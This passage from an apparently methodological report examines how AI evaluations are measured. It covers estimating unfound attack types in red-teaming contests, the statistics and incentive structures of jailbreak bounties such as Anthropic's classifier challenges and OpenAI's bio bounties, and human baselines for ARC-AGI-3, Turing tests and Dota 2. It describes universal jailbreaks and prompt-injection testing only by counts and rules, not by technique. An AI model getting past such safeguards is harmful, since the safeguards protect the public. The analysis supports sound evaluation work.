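so participants have missed about 20. If all types were equally easy to find and turned up at random, the number missed would on average be close to (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice). If some are harder to find than others, the number missed is larger. Unequal findability therefore turns the estimate into a lower bound, which is why it is usually reported as "at least 80". The bound can be very loose, because a thousand types that each take a million attempts to find would leave almost no trace in the data.

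A related estimator gives the probability that the next successful attack will be of a new type. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing* estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If the 60 types, 20 of them seen once, came from 400 successful attacks, the estimate is 20/400, or 5%. This works because a success picked at random would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if its type appeared once.

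An estimated 95% of future successes would belong to known types, a share called the *coverage*. Coverage can be this high even if participants found at most three quarters of the types, because the types they missed are rare.

Copying makes both estimates too low, so the search looks more complete than it is. Suppose other participants copy ten of the 20 types that had been seen once, adding one sighting of each. Ten types have now been seen once and 20 twice, so Chao's estimate drops from 80 to 62.5 and the Good–Turing estimate from 5% to 2.4%, even though participants have found no new types.

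Repeated attacks by one person also hide how much remains unfound. The 2026 contest had five clusters of near-identical attacks, containing 63, 11, 18, 6 and 19 attacks. Every cluster looks common by this count, and none seem to be missing. But four of the clusters came from one person each and the fifth from nine people, so counting people instead gives a Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share of 4/13, or 31%. A version of Chao's estimate for cases where no type was seen exactly twice gives 5 + (4 × 3)/2, or at least 11 clusters.

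Five clusters are far too few for a serious estimate. The analysts also kept only clusters that worked in three or more scenarios, so none could contain just one attack. But the example shows that the organiser should count each type once per participant. Dziemian and colleagues had the same problem when they compared attack strategies. Some people may have made many attempts with one strategy, and the analysts kept the duplicates because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

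### What software testers have learned

Software testers have used these methods more than AI evaluators have. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path it takes through the code as a species. In the paper's main example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million.

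After 12 hours, Chao's estimator gave a total of nearly 6,400 paths, of which the fuzzer had found 78%. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total was only 5,408. The estimator is supposed to give a lower bound, but its 12-hour figure was about 18% above the later estimate. The bound holds on average and for random sampling, but this fuzzer builds new inputs from its earlier discoveries.

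Böhme concluded that the estimators performed reasonably well despite this. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), however, found that when a fuzzer learns from its results, the usual estimators substantially understate the chance of further discoveries. An engineer who trusts them might stop orders of magnitude too early. People in a contest also learn from their results, so a Good–Turing estimate could be too low there as well.

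The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) point out that one input often reaches many new parts of a program together. In their example, the hundredth input raises the number of parts seen once from four to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such part, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's. The equivalent for a contest is the share of participants who found at least one thing that nobody else did, so a person with ten unique finds counts only once.

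Even a correct estimate describes only the process that produced the data, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. The Good–Turing estimate describes the risk that the next user will meet an unknown defect if the reports come from ordinary users, but the fuzzer's chance of finding one if they come from a fuzzer. In a contest, it describes the next success by this crowd under this prize scheme. To learn about other attackers, the organiser needs data from situations like the ones those attackers face, as Brunswik would have insisted.

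### Uses in AI testing

Li and colleagues come closest to a full application to AI. Their method gives an anytime-valid upper limit on the chance that the next session with an AI system will show a new kind of failure. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. The chance was only about 15% at the start, but the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that it was below 10%. The method also counts all failures equally, regardless of severity.

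The guarantee holds if test tasks are independent samples of real use, or are reweighted in a known way, and if the chance of finding a new failure never rises as testing continues. Both conditions are realistic for replayed user sessions, but in a contest, one clever idea can open up a family of new attacks and raise that chance.

Other borrowings are more modest. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach, which covers situations that never appeared in the data, to situations that appeared too rarely for a reliable judgement. Contest organisers could use the same idea to report the share of model–scenario pairs with fewer than, say, 100 attempts. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, uses the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen finds belong to different categories. The index is 65% for the five clusters in the 2026 contest.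 It measures how varied the attackers' finds are, but doesn't estimate what they have missed.

Theodoro also cites two uses of capture-recapture with language models. One estimated how complete a security audit was, and the other counted labelling errors but produced intervals too wide to improve on a simple count. Published estimates of how many weaknesses people missed in a red-teaming contest are much harder to find.

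An organiser can at least test the method on her own data. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests comparing an estimator's predictions with later discoveries. If 20 types have been seen exactly once in 400 successes, the estimated chance that the next success is a new type is 5%, so the next 40 successes should include about two new types. If they include eight, participants are probably learning or moving to new targets, and the organiser should not rely on the 5% estimate.

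## Jailbreak bounties: when only successes are reported

To estimate what people missed, an evaluator needs a record of what they found, and preferably of what they tried. Jailbreak bounties usually record only successes, because people report those to collect the money and have no reason to report failures. The published result therefore doesn't show how many people tried or for how long. If two developers each receive one valid report, one may have come from 50 people trying for an afternoon and the other from 5,000 people trying for a month.

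Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, reports the result of an earlier programme as one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of a set of forbidden questions. This result leaves out the number of attempts. Developers often have that number in their server logs, but readers see it only if the developer publishes it.

Many bounties pay only for the first success, which limits even the number of successes reported. Once someone has claimed the prize, everyone else has a reason to stop or move to another target. A single claim may therefore come from a model that only one participant could break or from one that a hundred could.

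### Who enters, and at what price

In a simple model of entry, a person tries if

chance of winning × prize > cost of trying

where the cost is mostly the value of their time. Suppose 1,000 people hear of a bounty that pays everyone who succeeds, and a serious try takes a week.

| Group | Cost of a week | Chance of breaking model A | Chance of breaking model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 beginners | $200 | 2% | 0.01% |
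| 90 skilled people | $1,000 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 experts | $4,000 | 60% | 20% |

A $15,000 prize for breaking model A attracts all 1,000 people, since even a beginner's chance is worth $300. About 42 of them succeed, or 4.2% of entrants. Nobody tries to break model B for the same prize, because even an expert's chance is worth only $3,000. If the prize rises to $25,000, the ten experts enter and two succeed on average. Model B's success rate among entrants is then 20%, almost five times that of model A, although only 0.3% of the 1,000 people would succeed if they all tried to break it.

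If only the first success earns the prize, each expert also has to consider how many others are competing. With m experts competing, each has a (1 − 0.8ᵐ)/m chance of winning. With three, each has about a 16% chance, worth just over $4,000 if the prize is $25,000. A fourth expert would stay out, because joining would lower each chance to about 15%, worth about $3,700.

| Prize for the first to break model B | Experts who enter | Chance that someone claims it |
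|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 0% |
| $25,000 | 3 | 49% |
| $50,000 | 10 | 89% |

Real people also enter for fun, reputation or the prospect of a job. Anthropic's public challenge ran for two days before the company offered any money. These motives effectively add to the prize, while a non-disclosure agreement reduces the reputation a winner can gain. Better-paid work makes entering less attractive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional security bugs, more than three times its reward for a biology jailbreak. Someone who can do both kinds of work may well choose the security bugs.

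### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests and answers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

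Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid both prizes and then also rewarded the other two finishers, for a total of $55,000. Anthropic's post on the challenge, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

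The 339 participants include only people who passed at least one level. A footnote gives the full totals of 13,960 users, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The four finishers are 1.2% of the 339 but 0.03% of all users. Anthropic says it wanted to measure performance against people with jailbreaking experience, which is reasonable, but the filter also removes experienced people who failed at the first level. In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, gives the number of participants as 339 and doesn't mention the filter.

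Readers of a plain bounty's results would have learned about little more than the four finishers. With the logs, Anthropic could also count how many people passed each level. Six passed level 7, and four of those passed level 8, the last level. Anthropic also used the logs to check its automated judge. It found that 0.26% of the judge's decisions would have changed on a second run, and it re-graded the two people who had fallen one level short. In a plain bounty, someone the judge wrongly failed might never have sent a report.

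Even with logs, one success gives little information about how often universal jailbreaks are found. If they were found at a constant rate, one in 3,700 hours would be compatible with anything from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

The reported result also depends on when the organiser stops. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have reported that nobody passed. The first finish came three days after the prize announcement. The money may have attracted stronger participants, or participants may have needed the practice. Daily counts of experienced participants before and after the announcement could help separate these explanations.

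### Known denominators and changing prizes

Anthropic had already run a private bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited took an active part. They sent in 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. If one in 339 such people could find a universal jailbreak, as in the public challenge, a group of 183 would find none 58% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible with equally strong defences, though the systems and questions differed.

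The prize also influenced how far participants pushed their attacks. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and counted an answer if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. Nine reports answered more than six questions this way, but none answered more than five with full detail. The paper acknowledges that because participants were paid for answers with half the detail, they might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives.

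Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a higher top reward of $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, the follow-up paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported four attacks that got the model to answer every question despite a system protecting it. The higher reward may have helped, but the first system had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and this system refused 0.07%, so this system was probably much easier to break.

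The follow-up paper compares four systems by the number of "high-risk" attacks per query. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions. The intervals below were calculated for this report as if queries were independent.

| System | High-risk attacks | Queries | Attacks per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
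| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

This is far better than a bare count of successes, but it doesn't show that the production version is the strongest. If it were as vulnerable as the earlier classifiers, it would still have accounted for at most one of their combined 14 high-risk attacks about 15% of the time.

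Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on. Participants now had less reason to finish or report an attack that answered six questions, which still counts as high-risk. The prize rules could therefore explain part of the fall in high-risk attacks per query, although the extra practice material would have had the opposite effect.

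### OpenAI's bounties and a championship for first breaks

OpenAI has also changed the terms of its biology bounties from one model to the next. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the attack not trigger moderation, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five.

| Announced | Model | Challenge | Main reward |
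|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt for ten questions | $25,000 for the first success, and $10,000 for the first team to succeed with several prompts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt for five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 for the first success |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | A predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |

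The number of questions greatly affects how hard the prize is to win. A prompt that has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently, will work on all the questions 11% of the time if there are ten and 33% of the time if there are five. The moderation rule makes the challenge harder by an unknown amount. Comparing an unclaimed prize under one set of terms with a claimed prize under another would therefore reveal little about which model was safer.

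All four programmes require a non-disclosure agreement, and the first three extend it to every prompt, answer and finding. Participants who fail can't publish their attempts. Outsiders depend on what OpenAI reports, for instance in the bounty section of *GPT-5.5*, its safety documentation for that model.

Gray Swan's first championship, in September 2024, had 25 anonymous models. The first person to break a model on any three harmful requests earned $1,000, or $2,000 if the model was among the last five still unbroken. Since the prize was the same for the first 20 models broken, participants had a reason to start with whichever looked easiest. But the organisers also paid $1,000 to each of the ten people who broke the most models, and planned to continue until a set number of people had broken every model. This gave participants reasons to attack models that others had already broken, and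 let the organisers learn how many people could break each one.

Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that participants in that championship broke some models within minutes, while the strongest took many hours but usually broke within about a day. These times depend on the size of the crowd. If one person takes 100 hours on average to break a model, with a chance of success that stays constant over time, 100 such people working independently will produce the first break after one hour on average.

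Organisers can also reward speed without ending the search at the first success. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a multi-level contest with a $10,000 prize pool. Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others solved, so they could still earn points from a level after another team had solved it. Microsoft counted all 370,724 submissions from the 224 teams, including failures.

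### The rule of three

When an evaluation produces no successes at all, statisticians often use the *rule of three* to put an upper limit on the success rate. The 95% upper limit is the success probability p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

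p ≈ 3/n

With 299 attempts the limit is about 1%, which agrees with Kaur's calculation.

Reflection AI ran prompt-injection tests of fixed size on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and recorded no failures in 949 episodes of one test and 560 of another. The rule of three gives upper limits of 0.32% and 0.54% on the failure rates. These limits are optimistic because the 949 episodes reuse 97 user tasks. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, there would be only 97 independent results and the limit would be about 3%. Every episode also used the same attack message, and Reflection warns that seeing no successful attacks does not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks.

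The rule still holds if the organiser stops whenever she likes. The limit can fall below the true rate, p, only if the first 3/p attempts all fail. This happens about 5% of the time, and no decision about when to stop can make it more likely.

Bounties violate the rule's other conditions. Suppose 300 beginners attack model B for fun and all fail. The rule gives an upper limit of 1% on each person's chance of success, which is correct for beginners. But the experts, who stayed away because the prize was too small, would each have had a 20% chance of succeeding.

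Letting participants choose their goals causes a similar problem. If a bounty pays for an answer to any of ten questions, participants might make 2,700 of their 3,000 attempts at one question and spread the rest evenly, leaving about 33 for each of the others. With no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.1% overall but 9% for each of those nine questions.

Clustering also makes it unclear whether n should be the number of queries or the number of hours. In the bounty on Anthropic's production version, participants found no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in 198,000 queries, or about 1,736 hours. The rule gives a limit of 15 such attacks per million queries, which makes the system sound almost unbreakable. Using hours instead gives a limit of one attack per 579 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. Hours are the more sensible unit because a participant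 sends many queries while developing a single attack.

### What an unclaimed bounty supports

Schneier (1998) argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* that an unclaimed prize doesn't show that a product is secure. For example, no bounty participant found an attack that got Anthropic's two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

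An unclaimed bounty shows that nobody submitted an attack that the judges accepted under the stated terms by the deadline. It also suggests that no eligible person who knew of the offer had a working attack ready that they would rather trade for the reward than keep. This second inference is about the price of an attack, and it is stronger when the prize is larger and more people are eligible.

The entry model can show how much stronger the evidence of robustness is when a larger prize goes unclaimed. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be like model B or to be one that nobody can break. If a first-success prize of $15,000 goes unclaimed, she learns nothing, because nobody would have entered in either case. The probability that the model is like B falls from 50% to 34% if the unclaimed prize is $25,000, and to 10% if it is $50,000.

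A developer could therefore learn more by raising the prize in steps until someone claims it, while keeping the model, the questions and the entry rules the same. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-5.5 in July 2026, when it doubled the reward and kept the original scope, but testing at the higher reward lasted only 18 days.

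## Comparing people with AI models: retries, drop-outs and the human reference score

When people and models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator estimates a success rate for each, and retries, drop-out and self-selection can distort either rate. The comparison is fair if people and models get the same number of attempts, the same information and the same time limit, and if the evaluator counts their failures the same way.

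AtCoder's 2025 heuristics final came close to testing people and AI on equal terms. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI model worked alone for ten hours under the same conditions as the human finalists and finished second. Most comparisons are much less closely matched.

### Best of many against a single try

Suppose a person and a model each solve a certain kind of puzzle in 20% of attempts. If the model gets ten independent attempts at each puzzle and the person gets one, the model will solve 89% of the puzzles and the person 20%, although they are equally good.

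The same mismatch can hide a real difference. Suppose a model solves 30% of puzzles on the first try and each person solves 10%. If ten people try every puzzle, and the evaluator counts a puzzle as solved by humans if at least one of them solves it, the human score will be about 65%. The model's score is less than half of that, even though it solves three times as many puzzles as any one person.

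ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for AI from the ARC Prize Foundation, which describes them as easy for humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) claims that people can solve 100% of the tasks in the first version. It bases this on two testers, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task. A model that scored 97% would match one of the testers but still appear to fall short of humans.

### ARC-AGI-3: what "100% solvable" means

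The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games called environments, each with several levels. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation published 25 environments and kept the other 110 private.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes testing members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment they solved. They had one attempt at each environment, which they had never seen before. The report concludes that humans can solve 100% of the environments, while the best AI model scored 0.5% at launch.

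ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people made 342 first plays of the public environments and solved the environment in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest environment, and two of 14 solved the hardest, bp35. One environment had 54 plays, but weighting every environment equally only raises the average to 45%.

Both figures are correct because ARC Prize accepted an environment if at least two people on a panel of about ten had solved it. If one person in five can solve an environment, a panel of ten will include at least two solvers 62% of the time. ARC Prize revised or dropped environments that failed this test, so the 100% is a condition for entering the benchmark and is weak evidence of how a typical person does.

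The technical report gives the panel size as exactly ten, but only five public environments have ten plays, and the others have between 11 and 54. If the organisers kept inviting players to bp35 until a second one succeeded, Haldane's correction would lower its estimated solve rate from 14% to 8%.

The 42% also depends on when people stopped. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. So most of the people who failed had given up. The pay encouraged this, because someone stuck on a hard environment could earn $5 sooner by moving on to an easier one. More patient players, or players offered a larger bonus, might have solved more.

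Two other rules raised the figure. A play counted as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, and the analysts excluded sessions in which people rushed through environments with little effort. At about nine environments each, the 486 participants would have made almost 4,400 attempts, but the report lists 2,893, and these rules may explain part of the difference. If the public environments lost plays at the same rate, and all the lost plays were failures, people succeeded in only 28% of plays.

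### A baseline made of finishers

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how few actions it needs. For each level that the model completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Each level's score has a cap of 115%, and later levels count for more. A model can't make up for missing levels by being quick on others, because its score for an environment can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

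The baseline h comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines it as the "upper median" of their action counts, which is the third-lowest count if four or five people finished and the higher count if only two did. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard later players had little chance of meeting.

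The new rule changes less than it seems to, because the upper median of two or three finishers is still the second-best player. Five of the 25 public environments had only two or three solvers, so the baseline for their last level, which carries the most weight, stayed the same. ARC Prize says the update, which also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, increased scores by about half a percentage point.

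At the hardest levels, the baseline comes from very few people. In bp35, nine of the 14 players completed level 7, six completed level 8 and two completed level 9. A median over all 14 players would give no action count for level 9, because 12 of them never finished it. As with METR's completion times, the people who failed have no effect on the baseline.

Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40. A model that completes the level in 80 actions scores 25%, although six of the ten people never completed it.

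The human reference score is 100% by definition, as a critic who posts as momom2 points out. The published results show how far every player got in the five public environments with exactly ten plays. If each completed level had earned full marks, the average player would have scored 67%. The real average must be lower, because many finishers needed more actions than the baseline. But momom2 goes too far in calling the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. ARC Prize published the rules and the human data needed to check them.

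Benchmarks define the human score differently. *VISTA* (2026) tests an AI system on ARC-AGI-3, whose human reference comes from people who succeeded, and on a second set of games, AI GameStore, whose reference is the median score of everyone who played each game. A claim that the system "matches humans" therefore means something different on each benchmark.

Researchers sometimes leave out failures on the AI side too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compares its agent's action counts with the human baseline only on the 143 of 183 public levels that the agent cleared. This at least limits the comparison to completed attempts on both sides, but the agent probably failed on the harder levels, where it would have needed more actions.

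### Why ARC Prize set aside its largest human dataset

In July 2025, ARC Prize put three of the games online, and within a month over 1,200 people had played more than 3,900 times. These results would have given ARC Prize far more human data, but it did not use them for scoring. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that ARC Prize wanted to compare a person's first play with a model's first play. It couldn't confirm that a player's first recorded game was their first, because people could play anonymously before logging in. Some players also kept practising until they reached the smallest possible number of actions.

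Models would have scored lower against a baseline from practised players. If first-time players need 20 actions for a level and practised ones need 10, a model that takes 20 scores 100% against the first group and 25% against the second.

The online players also seem to have been better or more persistent than the paid testers. ARC Prize reported that most people beat the preview games. In the controlled study, people solved the same three games in 16 of 33 plays, or 48%. The games may have changed in between, and the numbers are small, but we would expect a difference in this direction if people who enjoy puzzles are more likely to seek them out online and keep playing.

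### Retries, time and memory on the AI side

People and models got the same basic information about the controls, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. People had a time limit but no limit on actions, whereas ARC Prize stops a model's run once the model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

The technical report argues that this limit makes a negligible difference, since a model that took five times the baseline number of actions would earn only 4% on that level. But a stopped model also scores nothing on the levels it never reached. In an environment with five levels, a model might equal the baseline on every level except the third, where it needs six times as many actions. It would score 81% without the limit and 20% with it. A person with the same record could have continued, and might have set the baseline for the last two levels. ARC Prize's argument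 holds only if models that struggle on one level would also do badly on the later ones.

It is also easy to count retries differently for people and AI agents. People could restart a level at any time, and some did so after finding a solution, to complete it more efficiently. An AI agent can restart too, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that each restart counts as an action, and the agent's score depends on its total number of actions. The comparison is fair only if a person's actions before a restart also count towards the human baseline.

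Memory mattered most. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, which was released in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% on the semi-private environments with ARC Prize's standard test software, which lets it remember only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with software that also keeps its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. According to The Decoder, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the official software, which discarded its reasoning after each action.

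OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9% score. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits that score to the surrounding software. The software does make the difference, but the higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers did not have to forget what they were thinking after every move. The standard software is better for comparing models from different developers, because it treats them all alike.

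Each of Astra's two headline scores is also the best of six, one for each reasoning setting. With retained reasoning, picking the best score hardly matters, since the other five were between 96.7% and 98.6%. With the standard software, it makes a large difference, since the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

### What the late-2026 scores mean

A score near 100% means the model completed almost every level about as efficiently as a typical person who completed it, or more so. With retained reasoning and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

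The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so matching it is harder than matching a typical tester. Most testers failed to solve most of the public environments, and ARC Prize says the private ones are significantly more difficult. The evidence that Astra is better than most people at these games is therefore stronger than the phrase "matches the human baseline" suggests. In March, the same rule made the gap between people and AI look larger than it was, but a fairer human score of 40% or 50% would still have been 80 to 100 times the best model's 0.5%.

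The testers and the models may also have had different amounts of practice. The testers were new to ARC-AGI-3, while models can train on the public environments and on similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that models trained on such material for earlier versions of ARC-AGI, because a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's numbering of colours without being told it. Astra had presumably not seen the private environments, but it may have been more familiar with this type of game than the testers were.

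Matching people and models by cost would give another comparison. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each. ARC Prize calculates that a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. For the price of Astra's run, ARC Prize could have paid over 20 people to try each environment, and in nearly every environment at least one of them would probably have succeeded.

### Turing tests and the people who judge them

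In a Turing test, a person exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it was a human or a machine. The result depends on both how convincing the machine is and how good the judges are at spotting machines, so recruitment affects it. Keen volunteers who play repeatedly are probably harder to fool than people who take part once for money or course credit.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a series of tests with different kinds of participants. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), unpaid volunteers came to a public website through social media and could play as often as they liked. The 1,979 participants completed 6,845 games. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 games because the judge had met an AI in each of the last three, often because no other person was online, and had begun to expect one. They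 removed another 11 because the judge knew the human partner.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, instead paid 500 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each played one game, with a randomly assigned role and partner. The exclusions were much smaller, covering 32 people who had used the earlier website and seven who ended the game before their partner had sent a message.

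In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the judge talked to a person and an AI at the same time and had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen ran the test separately with 126 psychology students, who received course credit, and 158 paid Prolific participants. These numbers exclude 12 students and 11 Prolific participants who had been in a similar experiment. Jones and Bergen also dropped 31 games in which the judge barely talked to the partners. Each participant was due to judge four games, and 76% judged all four.

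| Test | Participants | Best AI system | How often judges took the AI for human | How often judges took the person for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpaid website visitors | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | Paid, one game each | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | Students, for course credit | GPT-4.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | Paid, up to eight games each | GPT-4.5 | 76% | 24% |

The two percentages in the 2025 rows add up to 100% because judges had to choose one of the two partners, so they can't be compared directly with those in the first two rows.

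GPT-4's pass rate rose from 2023 to 2024, as selection predicts, but only by four points. The 2024 figure comes from 100 games, with an interval of 44% to 63%, so the rise could easily be chance. GPT-3.5's pass rate rose far more. It passed in 14% of 28 games on the website, using the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, and in 50% of 101 games among the paid participants, using a slightly adapted prompt. That difference is too large to be chance. Less experienced judges may explain part of it, but the 2024 test also used a newer version of GPT-3.5.

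The retest also shows that the winner's curse had little effect on GPT-4's score. The 49.7% did not fall when GPT-4 was tested again, though we might expect that of the best result among 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings. This is probably because the original score was already based on 855 games. The scores of weaker combinations are less certain, since the website gave more games to those that were doing well, and one GPT-3.5 version played only 21.

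Repeat play had a clearer effect within the 2023 data. In judges' first games, GPT-4 with the best prompt passed 51% of the time and real people 63%. In later games, the rates calculated from the published totals were about 43% and 68%. The gap therefore grew from 12 points to about 25, although only 146 of GPT-4's games were later ones. Jones and Bergen also found that accuracy rose with the number of games a judge had played. Judges may have improved with practice, or good judges may have enjoyed the game and come back. Since 88% of participants played fewer than four games, the overall rates mostly describe beginners, which may be why the website and the paid sample gave such similar results for GPT-4.

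Among similar tests, the largest difference was between the two groups in 2025. All six AI systems did better with the Prolific participants, who picked the AI in 53% of all their games, while the students picked it in 39% of theirs. Llama 3.1, a Meta model, won 65% of its games with Prolific participants, significantly more than half, but 45% with students, so its result depended on how the judges were recruited.

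Pay is unlikely to be the main reason. Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better because they could ask about campus slang and places to eat, which a fellow student would know. The two groups also differed in average age (21 and 39), and the 2024 study found that older judges were less accurate. The paper's combined figures, 73% for GPT-4.5 and 56% for Llama, are averages that depend on how many people from each group happened to take part.

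The format of the test can matter more than any of this. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an open online game that over 1.5 million people played in a month, without registration or a limit on replays. AI partners passed as human in 40% of their games. When Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4 with one of this game's prompts on their own website, it passed in only 21% of 43 games. Chats lasted two minutes in the open game and up to five on the website, so players of the open game had less time to catch the AI.

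If an AI passes a test unless judges do significantly better than chance, the test is easier to pass with fewer judges. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges identified their partner correctly in 17 of 36 games, incorrectly in 16, and were undecided in three. The study concludes that the model passed, because correct and incorrect answers were about equally common. But 36 games are too few to rule out correct answers leading by as much as about 35 percentage points in the long run.

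### Thousands of games and a few winning teams

In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, its system for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Over four days, the AI won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%, according to Player.One.

Drop-outs hardly affect this figure. The human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of the AI's wins, according to *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods*, but the AI still won 99.0% of the games that people finished.

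But the win rate combines results from teams of very different skill. GamesBeat reports that only 22 teams won any games and that one of them won ten, almost a quarter of all human victories. The 115 people on winning sides had an average rating of 6,500, far above that of ordinary players. So 0.6% is much too high an estimate of an average team's chance of beating the AI, and much too low for the team that won ten times. Calculating that team's own win rate would also require knowing how many games it lost.

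People may also have learned to beat the AI. Human teams lost the first 458 games, which would happen only 7% of the time if they had the same 0.6% chance of winning every game. Strong teams arriving later could also explain this pattern, as could bad luck, though that is less likely.

OpenAI had opened the event partly to find out whether clever strategies could exploit the system, as they could with its earlier one-against-one bot. For that purpose, the important result is that one team won ten times. The other 7,000 games mainly show how rare such teams were among the participants. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot* turns the share of games in its text into a share of players in its headline. These shares can differ because people could play many times.

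### Which human teams count in a hacking contest

In Palisade Research's March 2025 matchup, the best AI team's rank also depended on whether teams that solved nothing were counted. A week later, Palisade entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest that Hack The Box runs every year. Petrov and Volkov report that 8,129 human teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The best AI agent came 859th, which puts it in the top 11% of registered teams and the top 22% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

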